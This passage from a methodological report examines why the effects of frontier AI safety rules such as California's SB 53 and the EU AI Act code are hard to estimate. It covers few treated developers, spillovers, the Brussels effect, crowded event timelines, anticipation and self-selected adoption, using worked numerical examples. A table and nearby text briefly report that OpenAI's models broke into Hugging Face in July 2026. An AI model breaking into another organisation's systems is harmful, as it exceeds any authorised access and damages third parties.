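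The comparisons of all 50 states have a different defect because most states have no frontier developer. Including Wyoming, for example, would increase the number of labellings without adding any information about how a developer behaves when no law applies. Proposition 99 suited this design because every state has smokers, whose purchases can rise or fall.

A p-value above 5% is not evidence that a rule failed. If only one of twelve developers comes under a rule and it then shows the largest change, the p-value is 1/12, or 8.3%, the lowest this design can give.

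### More observations from the same developers

An obvious response to having few developers is to count their models, releases or evaluations instead. If four companies release 25 models each, the study would have 100 observations rather than four.

The trouble is that releases from the same company are not independent. They share managers, safety staff, budgets and policies. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to any rule, a company's typical testing time fluctuates from one period to the next with a standard deviation of five days, and that individual releases in the same period vary around the typical figure with a standard deviation of ten. With m releases in the period, the variance of the company's average is:

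5² + 10²/m

The standard deviation of that average is 11.2 days for one release, 5.9 for ten and 5.1 for 100, and no number of releases can bring it below five. For this purpose, the 100 releases contain about as much information as five independent ones, so a researcher who treated all 100 as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 1.1 days and be far too confident.

Permutation tests have the same limit. If a law applies to companies, the researcher can reassign the "treated" label between companies, but not between model releases. With one treated developer out of twelve, there are only twelve possible assignments, even if the data include a hundred model evaluations.

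Some methods rely on many observations within each unit for certainty. Alvarez and colleagues point out that the usual justification for these methods assumes no shocks hit the whole unit at once. Such shocks are easy to find in frontier AI. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 could have changed how OpenAI tests every model it releases afterwards, so a researcher with hundreds of evaluations from before and after that month would mostly be measuring the same shock repeatedly.

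Data on individual releases would be more useful if a rule applied to only some of a company's models. A study could then compare the company's models just above and just below a computing threshold. But the same staff would probably test both, and a company that improved its procedures for the covered models might use the improved procedures for the rest.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Research on Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT can have thousands of observations but only one treated unit, Italy. The Italian data protection authority imposed the ban on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access from Italy. The authority lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. Economists used the ban to study how losing ChatGPT affected programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code.

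Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. This was the only significant result among eight estimates for those two days (four measures of activity in two groups of users), and the effect disappeared over the next three working days.

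Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered 36,358 users, added Spain to the controls and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant change in output overall, but less experienced users became about two percentage points more likely to record some output on a given day, from an average of 23%. They suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down.

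Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, and matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban and by 15.2% among novices.

The studies differ in their time window, their controls and their measure of output, so both could be right. But some of the disagreement probably comes from analytical choices. In the 2024 paper, the overall effect is small and insignificant when the model allows Italy and the control countries to follow separate time trends. Without those trends, the estimate almost doubles to 1.2 percentage points and is significant at the 1% level. Eight working days of data are too few to show which version is right.

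It's also unclear how many Italians really lost access. Bonabi and colleagues checked their results using only the first week of the ban because they expected that few people would yet be using virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. But Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day and then faded.

All three papers cluster their standard errors for GitHub activity by user. This accounts for someone who codes a lot on Monday being likely to do so on Tuesday, but it treats different Italians as independent. The ban applied to the whole country, and anything else that affected Italian programmers in those weeks, such as the timing of holidays or a deadline at a large employer, would have affected many of them at once. The standard errors don't account for this. Clustering by country would not solve the problem, because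 Italy would then be the only treated unit, and the formula sets the variance of a single treated unit to zero.

As reported, the 6.4% fall in productivity is about three standard errors from zero. If each country's average activity also fluctuated independently by 3% from month to month, the standard error for a comparison of Italy with two other countries would nearly double. The fall would then be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero and no longer statistically significant. The true size of such fluctuations is unknown, but the paper's check on earlier trends gives some reason for caution. Seven and eight weeks before the ban, Italian activity relative to the controls was 6 to 7% higher than in the last week before it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were about as large as the estimated effect of the ban.

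A permutation test across countries would be even weaker, because the lowest possible p-value is 25% with Italy and three controls, and 33% with two controls. The reported significance levels therefore describe how precisely the studies measured the difference between Italian and other users in those weeks, and the evidence that the ban caused this difference is weaker.

Even a perfect estimate would reveal little about frontier rules, because the studies measured what programmers did without ChatGPT, not how OpenAI tested its models, secured them or reported incidents. OpenAI's one change, its response to the authority's privacy concerns, does not appear in the GitHub data. The studies were also possible only because the ban applied only in Italy, so programmers in Turin who lost access could be compared with programmers in Lyon who kept it. More careful testing of a model usually benefits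 customers in both places, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

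## One global product under many rulebooks

Difference-in-differences and synthetic control both need comparison units that the rule does not affect. They rely on what statisticians call the no-interference assumption, that one unit's outcome does not depend on which rule applies to another. Frontier developers sell the same models everywhere and watch one another closely, so a rule that covers one place or company can easily change what happens in others.

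### How spillovers bias an estimate

Suppose that the treated unit and the control have parallel trends, and let d be the change in each without the rule. The rule changes the treated unit's outcome by t, and a share s of that effect reaches the control:

change in the treated unit = d + t

change in the control = d + s × t

estimate = (d + t) − (d + s × t) = t(1 − s)

Take two invented developers, A and B, which each give outside testers 10 days with a new model. Both would have moved to 12 days anyway. A rule that applies only to A adds another eight, so A ends up at 20. The estimate then depends on what B does:

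| B's reaction to A's rule | s | B's testing time afterwards | Estimated effect (true effect: 8 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 12 days | 8 days |
| Copies half of the increase | 0.5 | 16 days | 4 days |
| Matches A | 1 | 20 days | 0 days |
| Tests less, to release ahead of A | −0.25 | 10 days | 10 days |

If B matches A, both companies' customers get products that have been tested for eight more days because of the rule, but the rule's estimated effect is zero, as it would be if everyone had ignored it. Collecting more data would make the researcher more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

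A researcher who knew s could divide the estimate by 1 − s to recover t. This works badly when s is close to one. If s is really 0.9, the estimate is 0.8 days, and dividing by 0.1 gives the correct eight days. Someone who thought s was 0.95 would divide by 0.05 and get 16. The division also multiplies any random error in the estimate by ten or twenty.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to take its Fable 5 model and the more powerful Mythos offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's public release, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. A study comparing the models' availability in America and Europe would have found no difference, even though the order had removed them from both.

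Economists met the same problem in studies of local policies. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, proves a general version of the formula, in which the estimate equals the total effect of the policy on the treated units minus the average spillover on the controls. He uses it to explain a dispute over Empowerment Zones, an American programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with mostly distant areas whose applications had failed, and found large reductions in poverty. Another compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. The two results are compatible if the zones also helped nearby areas.

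Synthetic control can suffer more, because it may put a large weight on one affected unit. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that the method can favour such units, since the places most similar to the treated one often have the closest ties to it. The study of California's tobacco programme, Proposition 99, is a possible example. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) lists the programme among policies with spillovers on nearby areas, and neighbouring Nevada made up 23.4% of synthetic California. If Proposition 99 had changed Nevada's cigarette sales by 10 packs per person, synthetic California would have moved by 2.3 packs, or about 12% of the estimated effect. The direction of the bias is unclear, because Californians who crossed the border to avoid the tax would have made the programme look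 more effective than it was, while anti-smoking attitudes that spread to Nevada would have made it look less effective.

Assigning the rule at random would not solve this. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that a randomised comparison can also be wrong in either direction, because treated units may affect one another as well as the controls.

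### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the European Union's influence on business outside its borders. The effect is de facto when companies apply the European standard to all their customers, even those European law does not protect, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws.

Bradford argues that the de facto Brussels Effect requires five conditions. The market has to be too large for companies to abandon. The regulator needs the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. The rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, which is why rules on consumer products spread more easily than taxes on capital. Finally, following one standard must be cheaper or easier than following several.

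The de jure form often follows from the de facto one. Exporters that have paid to meet the European standard have a reason to lobby for the same law at home, so that their local competitors bear the cost too. Governments may also copy a law because it saves them the work of writing one, or because a trade agreement requires it.

The EU AI Act meets several of these conditions. A developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters, because the Act applies to any model on the EU market. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive. But switching off one feature for European users is cheap, so the pressure towards a single standard varies from one duty to another.

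Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast that both forms were likely for parts of the EU's AI regulation, and that the EU would have more influence of this kind than the United States or China. They were writing about the proposed Act, and the Commission's original proposal had no separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, so their forecast was not specifically about the frontier rules.

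Events since then are consistent with a de facto Brussels effect but don't demonstrate one. Four of the five large American developers signed the EU code's safety chapter, and they have kept selling in Europe. But most of them had written safety frameworks before the Act's frontier duties began, so a developer that follows one framework worldwide may be continuing its own practice. Demonstrating a Brussels effect would require evidence that a company changed its conduct outside Europe because of the European rule, such as internal documents or a change that only the European rule required.

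The de jure evidence is also ambiguous. The American state laws share many provisions with the EU code, but CSIS attributes the broad agreement between regimes to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies" and finds that they still differ on key definitions and scope. California could have taken the idea of a safety framework from Brussels, from the companies, or from both. If it took the idea from Brussels, SB 53 is partly an effect of European regulation, and it would be a mistake for a study to treat California as independent of Europe.

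### Evidence from data-protection law

The best measurements of a European rule's effect abroad concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, taking 21 snapshots before the GDPR took effect and 12 after. In each snapshot they counted the outside domains each homepage contacted, such as those of advertising and analytics companies. These contacts can pass on visitors' personal data, especially if the outside company then places a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same device later.

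The GDPR covers sites based in the EU and sites elsewhere that serve people in the EU. It does not cover a site outside the EU with an audience outside the EU, a group that made up 62% of the sample. For each group, Peukert and colleagues estimated the sudden change when the law took effect, after allowing for separate trends before and after that date:

| Site's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those placing cookies |
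|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

If the GDPR caused the whole 2.2% fall among sites it did not cover, then s is 2.2/7.6, or 0.29, relative to fully European sites. A difference-in-differences study would subtract one figure from the other and report a fall of 5.4 percentage points instead of 7.6. But if something else reduced contacts by 2.2% everywhere in the same weeks, 5.4 is correct. The four estimates alone are not enough to tell a spillover from a worldwide shock.

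Peukert and colleagues acknowledge that strong causal claims are difficult because they have no clear control group, so they rely on timing. They found that contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more when the GDPR took effect than after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018 and damaged trust in Facebook. This makes the GDPR, rather than the scandal, the most plausible explanation for the sudden drop.

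It is less clear why sites outside the law reacted. Some may have preferred a single standard, as the Brussels effect predicts. Others may have been unsure whether the GDPR applied to them, because its territorial limits were unsettled, and wary of a maximum fine that had risen to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The researchers also inferred each site's audience from clues such as its language and web address, so some sites they classed as outside the law may have had European users.

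The spillover was partly temporary. The total number of outside contacts returned to its earlier path almost immediately. Contacts that placed cookies stayed lower at the sites the law covered, but by about October they had returned at the other sites to the level seen just before the GDPR. The value of s therefore depends on when a researcher measures it.

The value could easily be different for frontier AI. Less popular websites accounted for most of the decline, whereas frontier developers are large companies that can afford lawyers and separate settings for each country. Developers also can't easily train a model differently for each country, the way a website can load different code for visitors from different places.

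### What can differ from place to place

The value of s depends mainly on the type of conduct:

| Conduct | Can it differ by place? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hardly at all | The same trained model usually serves every market |
| Security of the model's weights | Hardly at all | A thief needs only one copy, wherever it is |
| Testing and repairs before release | A little | A developer that fixes a fault for one market has little reason to leave it in elsewhere |
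| Filters and product features | Often | The developer can switch them on or off by country |
| Release dates | Often | The developer can open each market separately |
| Reports to a regulator | Entirely | Each regulator receives what its own law requires |

A local rule can affect even the data used to train a model. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked Meta to delay training its models on Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe, according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*. If a company leaves out European posts, the resulting model is the same for users in Ohio and Dublin.

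Comparisons between jurisdictions are least useful for the conduct that matters most for catastrophic risk. If SB 53 led a developer to protect its weights better, people in every country would benefit, so comparing California with Britain would show no difference. The same comparison could easily show a local change, such as a new report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

### Models and features withheld from Europe

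The best data are on release dates. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

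Of the 68 cases in the two markets, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, especially for the use of personal data in training. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and enforcement began after the data ended. The companies neither delayed nor withheld any publicly released model in the first five months of 2026, though they limited some models to selected organisations.

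The causes are less certain than the dates, because GovAI had to infer them from public sources, including the companies' own explanations. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its next multimodal model, which could process images, audio and video as well as text. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now*. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay, but the announcement came a month after the Irish authority's request, which supports Meta's account. When Meta's assistant reached 41 European countries the following year, it handled only text at first.

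The UK and EU have broadly similar data-protection laws, so having such a law cannot by itself explain the difference between 7% and 11%. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. The web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the United States, but access for software developers began in both places at the same time, so the obstacle probably concerned the consumer service rather than the model itself.

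Apple's Siri AI, the assistant it presented in June 2026, allows a similar comparison between devices. Apple has withheld it from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, but ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that the restrictions do not cover the UK. Mac users in the EU have had it since September, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, a German news report. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to all these devices. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires Apple to give rival assistants comparable access to the iPhone and iPad, but not to the Mac. This suggests that the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act, led Apple to withhold the assistant.

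The Commission disputes that its law is to blame. Its spokesperson said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of finding a way to comply, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. The dispute is mostly about responsibility. A law can delay a product without forbidding it, if the company would have released it sooner under a different law. An earlier delay gives some idea of how long this one might last. Apple Intelligence, the company's wider set of AI features, reached the EU about five months after other markets, as Infobae's *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (2026) reports.

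These cases can show how much longer Europeans waited, but they provide little evidence about whether the rules made any model safer. They can also understate the delay the rules cause. If a developer delays a release everywhere for a month while it finishes its European paperwork, the EU's delay relative to the United States is zero, and s equals one for that month.

### Estimating an effect despite spillovers

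If the rule leaves some controls unaffected, a researcher can use only those as the comparison group. Butts shows that this recovers the total effect as long as those controls would have followed the same trend as the treated units without the rule. The researcher needs to know which units the rule could have affected, but not how strongly it affected them. For local policies, units beyond a certain distance often count as unaffected, though Butts warns that this fails when a shock spreads through the whole economy.

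For frontier developers, "distance" would have to mean something like the share of revenue from Europe. A Chinese developer with no European customers might count as unaffected, but it answers to a different government and may follow a different trend. It could also copy a safety method that its competitors published because of a European rule.

If every control is affected to some degree, the researcher can assume a pattern for the spillover. Suppose three developers earn 30%, 20% and 5% of their revenue in Europe, and after a European rule their testing times rise by 11, 9 and 6 days. These numbers lie on a straight line:

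increase = 5 + 0.2 × European share of revenue (in %)

If the rule's effect is proportional to that share, a developer with no European revenue would have added five days anyway, and the rule added six days at the first developer. Comparing the first developer with the third would put the rule's effect at five days.

The answer depends largely on the assumed line. The Brussels effect suggests a different pattern, in which any developer that stays in the European market adopts the full standard for all its customers. In that case, the rule would have had about the same effect on all three, and the differences between them would have other causes. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* offers a more sophisticated method that can often work even when the rule affects every control, but it too requires assumptions about the pattern of spillovers, as well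 as many observations from before the rule.

Researchers can avoid most of the problem by studying an outcome specific to one place, such as whether a developer reports incidents to the AI Office but not to California, or blocks a risky feature only in Europe. Such a study can give a credible answer, but to a narrower question than whether the rule lowered catastrophic risk.

The remaining option is to estimate the worldwide effect without a control, by using each developer's past to forecast what it would have done without the rule. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) considers forecasts alongside ordinary controls. In the example of developers A and B, suppose B copied half of A's increase, so A reached 20 days and B reached 16. A correct forecast of 12 days for both would give an effect of eight days at A and a spillover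 of four days at B. The ordinary comparison of A with B would give an effect of only four days.

The forecast, however, has to be right. If it were 14 days instead of 12, the estimated effects would fall to six and two, while the difference between A and B would still be four. Comparing developers cancels out an error common to both forecasts, but it also cancels out any effect of the rule common to both developers. For conduct that is the same everywhere, such as training or the security of weights, the effect can be estimated only by comparison with the forecast, and that estimate will include the effect of anything else that changed the developers' conduct at the same time.

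## Before-and-after comparisons in the crowded calendar of 2025 and 2026

An interrupted time series is the standard way to forecast a developer's conduct from its own past. The researcher fits a trend to the outcome before the rule begins, extends it past the start date, and treats the gap between the extended trend and the actual outcome as the rule's effect. The method doesn't require a control group, but it does require a period in which little else changed.

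### Projecting the old trend

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They use monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, for 36 months before the ban and 23 months after. Admissions fell by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.5% to 13.6%, and adjusting for the seasons barely changed the estimate.

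The usual equation is:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here T counts the months, T₀ is the month the rule begins, and X is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before the rule, β₂ is the jump when it begins, and β₃ is the change in slope.

Suppose a developer gives outside testers eight days with a new model in month 0 and adds half a day every month. A rule begins in month 12. Testing time jumps by three days, then grows by 0.75 days a month instead of 0.5. By month 18, the testers get 21.5 days. The old trend would have reached 17, so the estimated effect is 4.5 days. Someone who only compared month 18 with month 6, when testers got 11 days, would credit the rule with 10.5 days.

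The tutorial first printed the last term of the equation as β₃TX, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected it in their *Corrigendum* (2020). With the original form, β₂ would be zero in this example, because β₂ would measure the jump at month 0 instead of month 12.

The smoking ban suited the method because it had a clear start date, the short-term effects of smoke on the heart fade quickly, and there were hundreds of admissions every month. The main threat to such a study is another event at about the same time. The National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005) makes this objection to before-and-after studies of gun laws, since economic conditions and police activity may also change over the same period.

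### Fifteen events in fifteen months

For frontier developers, the list of other events is long:

| Date | Event | Developers most directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code | Those that sign |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU AI Act's frontier duties begin | Those on the EU market |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Those above the state thresholds |
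| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Those above the state thresholds |
| December 2025 | New York's governor approves the RAISE Act, subject to amendment | Those above the state thresholds |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Those above the state thresholds |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a newly launched model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time | OpenAI |
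| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the final RAISE Act | Those above the state thresholds |
| June 2026 | The US government orders Anthropic to take two models offline | Anthropic |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Those above the state thresholds |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's enforcement powers begin | Those on the EU market |
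| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic announce pauses in some of their training | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| September 2026 | OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber capability | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Those that sign |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as several other state AI laws. A survey of state laws on the legal-news site Mondaq lists three others from California, on training-data disclosure, companion chatbots and AI in healthcare, as well as Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act.

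Some of the pressure came from developers' own safety frameworks, in which they promise stricter safeguards once a model reaches set levels of ability, called capability thresholds. A more capable model can therefore change a company's conduct without any new law. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex and its *Path to Astra* (2026) record two such steps in cyber capability, about seven months apart.

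An equation that gave each of the 15 events its own jump and its own change in slope would have 30 unknowns, but July 2025 to September 2026 provides only 15 monthly observations. Monthly data also cannot separate the effects of two events in the same month.

A researcher might instead look for the date at which conduct changed most. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against choosing the model based on the data, because this raises the chance of mistaking a random fluctuation for an effect. If someone tested each of 15 dates at the 5% level and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

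### More causes than revisions

Safety frameworks are among the few records of developers' conduct that outsiders can follow over time, but most have only one or two public versions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions from all twelve developers that have published a framework. Anthropic has nine labelled versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver have two each, and the other five developers have one.

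Two versions give one change. Microsoft published its versions in February 2025 and February 2026, and the first six events in the table fall between them. If d is the total change on some scale, and e₁ to e₆ are the contributions of the six events, then:

d = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅ + e₆

A single before-and-after difference can't separate the effects of six events. If the new framework included ten more days of testing, SB 53 could have added all ten, added none, or even removed five while the other events added 15. Factors not on the list, such as a change of management, could also have contributed.

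OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides even less information. Its second version dates from April 2025, before every event in the table. OpenAI has since published a governance framework, but it is a separate document and can't be used as a later measurement of the Preparedness Framework.

Additional versions of a framework help separate the effects of different events only if they fall between those events. xAI revised its framework in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. The signing of SB 53, the federal order and the approval of the RAISE Act all came between the first two revisions, so comparing those versions can show only their combined effect.

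Sometimes a company states why it changed its framework. In the first version of its framework, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements every six months. In the second, it promised to do so at least every twelve months, and the changelog attributes the new schedule to "regulatory obligations". This is good evidence that regulation affected the framework, though here it weakened a promise. The changelog doesn't name the regulation, but the EU code is a plausible candidate because it requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. However, the explanation covers only one of the 21 material changes that Zhu counted in Microsoft's revision.

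### Acting before the start date

Companies know months ahead when a law will start, and frontier developers helped shape the drafts. A rule can therefore have some of its effect before it starts, which economists call anticipation. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) cites studies of anticipation in tax reform, environmental regulation and job training.

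Zhu's collection contains two likely examples, both dated shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic dated the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework 19 December 2025, and xAI dated a new version of its framework 30 December. Anthropic has withdrawn its first version, but the July 2026 version commits the company to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. According to Zhu, this commitment follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly.

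A study that divides the data at 1 January would count both documents as "before". Zhu compares revisions before and after that date, without drawing a causal conclusion, and xAI's December revision is in the earlier group. In that revision, xAI materially changed four existing commitments, strengthening three of them, and added five new ones. If SB 53 prompted those improvements, the comparison counts them as having happened without the law.

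Fenaroli gives a formula for the resulting error:

effect = estimate + anticipation − difference in trends

Suppose a developer gives testers 10 days in November, 16 in December to prepare for a new law, and 20 in January. Without the law, it would have stayed at 10. The law's effect in January is therefore 10 days, but comparing January with December shows only four, because the developer had already added six days in anticipation of the law.

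Anticipation can also make an effect look too large. Some people about to qualify for Medicare Part D, an American programme that covers prescription drugs, may have put off buying medicine until it started. If so, spending dipped beforehand and the later jump exaggerated the programme's effect. Similarly, if a developer rushed out a lightly tested model in December to avoid a reporting duty in January, average testing time would dip and then recover.

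Moving the dividing line back to the day the governor signed SB 53 would capture the preparations made in December. But it would miss any response to earlier drafts, and it would put the federal order and the RAISE Act in the "after" period. An early change also isn't necessarily anticipation. If testing time rose in autumn 2025, the developer may have been preparing for SB 53 or about to release a more capable model. Fenaroli shows that researchers cannot use data from before the start date to distinguish anticipation from a difference in trends.

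Companies may even respond to rules that are never enacted. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require independent audits or evaluations before release. None has become law, but a developer that expects one to pass has a reason to start audits or evaluations now.

### Control outcomes and later start dates

Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest several remedies for simultaneous events, including adding a control outcome that the other events would affect but the rule would not. Frontier rules concern catastrophic risk, so testing for ordinary factual errors might serve as the control. If, after January 2026, a developer increased testing time by 50% for biological-weapons risk and by 40% for factual errors, a bigger testing budget would probably explain most of the 50% increase. That explanation would be much less convincing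 if the time spent testing for factual errors had not changed.

This check can't rule out every rival cause. The Hugging Face breach gave developers a reason to test more for hacking but not for factual errors, so it could explain a rise in hacking tests even if the control outcome stayed flat. The rule could also lower the control outcome if the company moved staff from unregulated tests to regulated ones, and the comparison would then overstate the rule's effect.

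Another remedy is to compare developers that come under the rule at different times. SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 comes under them in January 2027. If the large developers changed their conduct in January 2026 and this one changed a year later, no single event in the industry could explain both changes. But New York's law and the first part of Illinois's law start on the same day in 2027 and use the same revenue threshold. A company that grows past $500 million may also be hiring safety staff for reasons unrelated to the rules.

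Researchers can also study what happens when a rule ends. The federal order of December 2025 requires the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If a court suspended SB 53, researchers could see whether developers dropped any of the practices they had adopted. Developers that signed the EU code would still have reasons to keep many of those practices, so the fact that they kept them would not prove that SB 53 had been irrelevant.

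### How strong a rival cause would have to be

A researcher who can't remove the rival causes can still calculate how strong they would have to be to explain away the result. Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, took this approach to American gun laws, where dozens of studies had produced no consensus. They allowed everything else to vary within stated limits instead of assuming it stayed the same. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, added confidence intervals that also allow for statistical noise.

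One type of limit restricts how sharply a trend can bend. In the earlier example, the estimate of 4.5 days assumed that testing time would have kept growing by half a day a month. If that growth could itself have increased by up to 0.1 days every month from month 12, the forecast for month 18 could be too low by as much as 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.7 = 2.8 days, which leaves an effect of at least 1.7 days. For the bend to account for the whole 4.5 days, monthly growth would have to increase by about 0.16 days every month, more than tripling in seven months.

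The other common limit uses the size of past disturbances. Suppose developer A comes under a rule and developer B doesn't. In the three quarters before the rule, the gap between their testing times changes by −1, +0.5 and +2 days. In the first quarter under the rule, it widens by five days. The largest earlier change was two days. If other causes could move the gap by up to M times as much, then:

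5 − 2M ≤ effect ≤ 5 + 2M

If a rival cause was at most as large as the largest earlier disturbance (M = 1), the effect lies between three and seven days. If it could have been up to 2.5 times as large (M = 2.5), the effect lies between zero and ten days, so a rival cause would have to be at least that large to explain the whole result.

The limit applies to each quarter's change, so the possible error accumulates. After three quarters it could reach 6M, so even with M = 1, an estimated effect of five days would be consistent with no effect. Noise widens the range further. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that Rambachan and Roth's intervals tend to widen when the earlier difference in trends is uncertain, which is appropriate when the history is short.

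*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) allows other benchmarks, such as the average earlier disturbance instead of the largest. The average here is about 1.2 days, so the threshold becomes 4.3 times the average. The rival cause still has to account for five days, even though 4.3 sounds more reassuring than 2.5.

Accounting for anticipation changes the estimate, even with the same data. If the two-day rise in the quarter just before the rule was preparation for it, those two days are part of the effect, and the largest remaining disturbance is one day. Fenaroli's formula then gives a range for M = 1 of 5 + 2 ± 1, or six to eight days, instead of three to seven.

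For the rules of 2025 and 2026, M = 1 is hard to defend, because it means assuming that rival causes were no stronger after the rule began than before. A developer's record up to mid-2025 predates both the Hugging Face breach and the EU's binding frontier duties. Events that affect only A or only B cause the most trouble, because comparing A with B doesn't cancel them out.

Knowing the direction in which other causes pushed the outcome can be enough to put a limit on a law's effect. Rambachan and Roth give the example of a second policy that starts at the same time and pushes the outcome the same way. If everything else that happened around January 2026 encouraged more testing, and companies did not change their testing in anticipation of SB 53, an estimated increase of five days would mean that the law added at most five. The federal order is the most likely exception, because a company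 that expected the courts to strike down SB 53 had a reason to delay complying with it.

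## Comparing developers that accepted a rule with those that did not

Meta refused to sign the EU code, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI accepted its safety chapter. Each company made its own choice, probably for reasons that also affect how carefully it tests its models. Using Meta as the control therefore wouldn't show whether the code caused whatever the other four do better.

Economists call adoption endogenous when a company or government adopts a rule for reasons that also affect the outcome under study. This happens with frontier AI because companies choose whether to accept voluntary rules and help decide the content of both voluntary and binding rules.

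### Policies as responses

The general argument comes from research on American states. In *Unnatural Experiments?*, Besley and Case (2000) point out that states make policy in response to their own economic and political conditions. Their example is workers' compensation, which pays employees who are injured at work. If a state raises these benefits because its economy is booming, comparing it with other states will mix the effects of the benefits with those of the boom.

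*Unnatural Experiments?* compared difference-in-differences with a method that uses an instrumental variable, meaning something that makes a policy more likely but affects the outcome in no other way. Its instruments were political variables. A later study, *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments?*, used the timing of state elections as an instrument for cigarette and beer taxes, and its results differed considerably from those of the conventional method.

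This method needs many adoption decisions, and frontier AI has had few. An instrument would also have to make some developers more likely than others to accept a rule, and California's election calendar would not do this because it is the same for all of them.

### The direction of the bias

Suppose a voluntary code leads every company that signs it to give outside testers two more days with a new model. A researcher compares the signatories with a company that refused and that the code did not affect:

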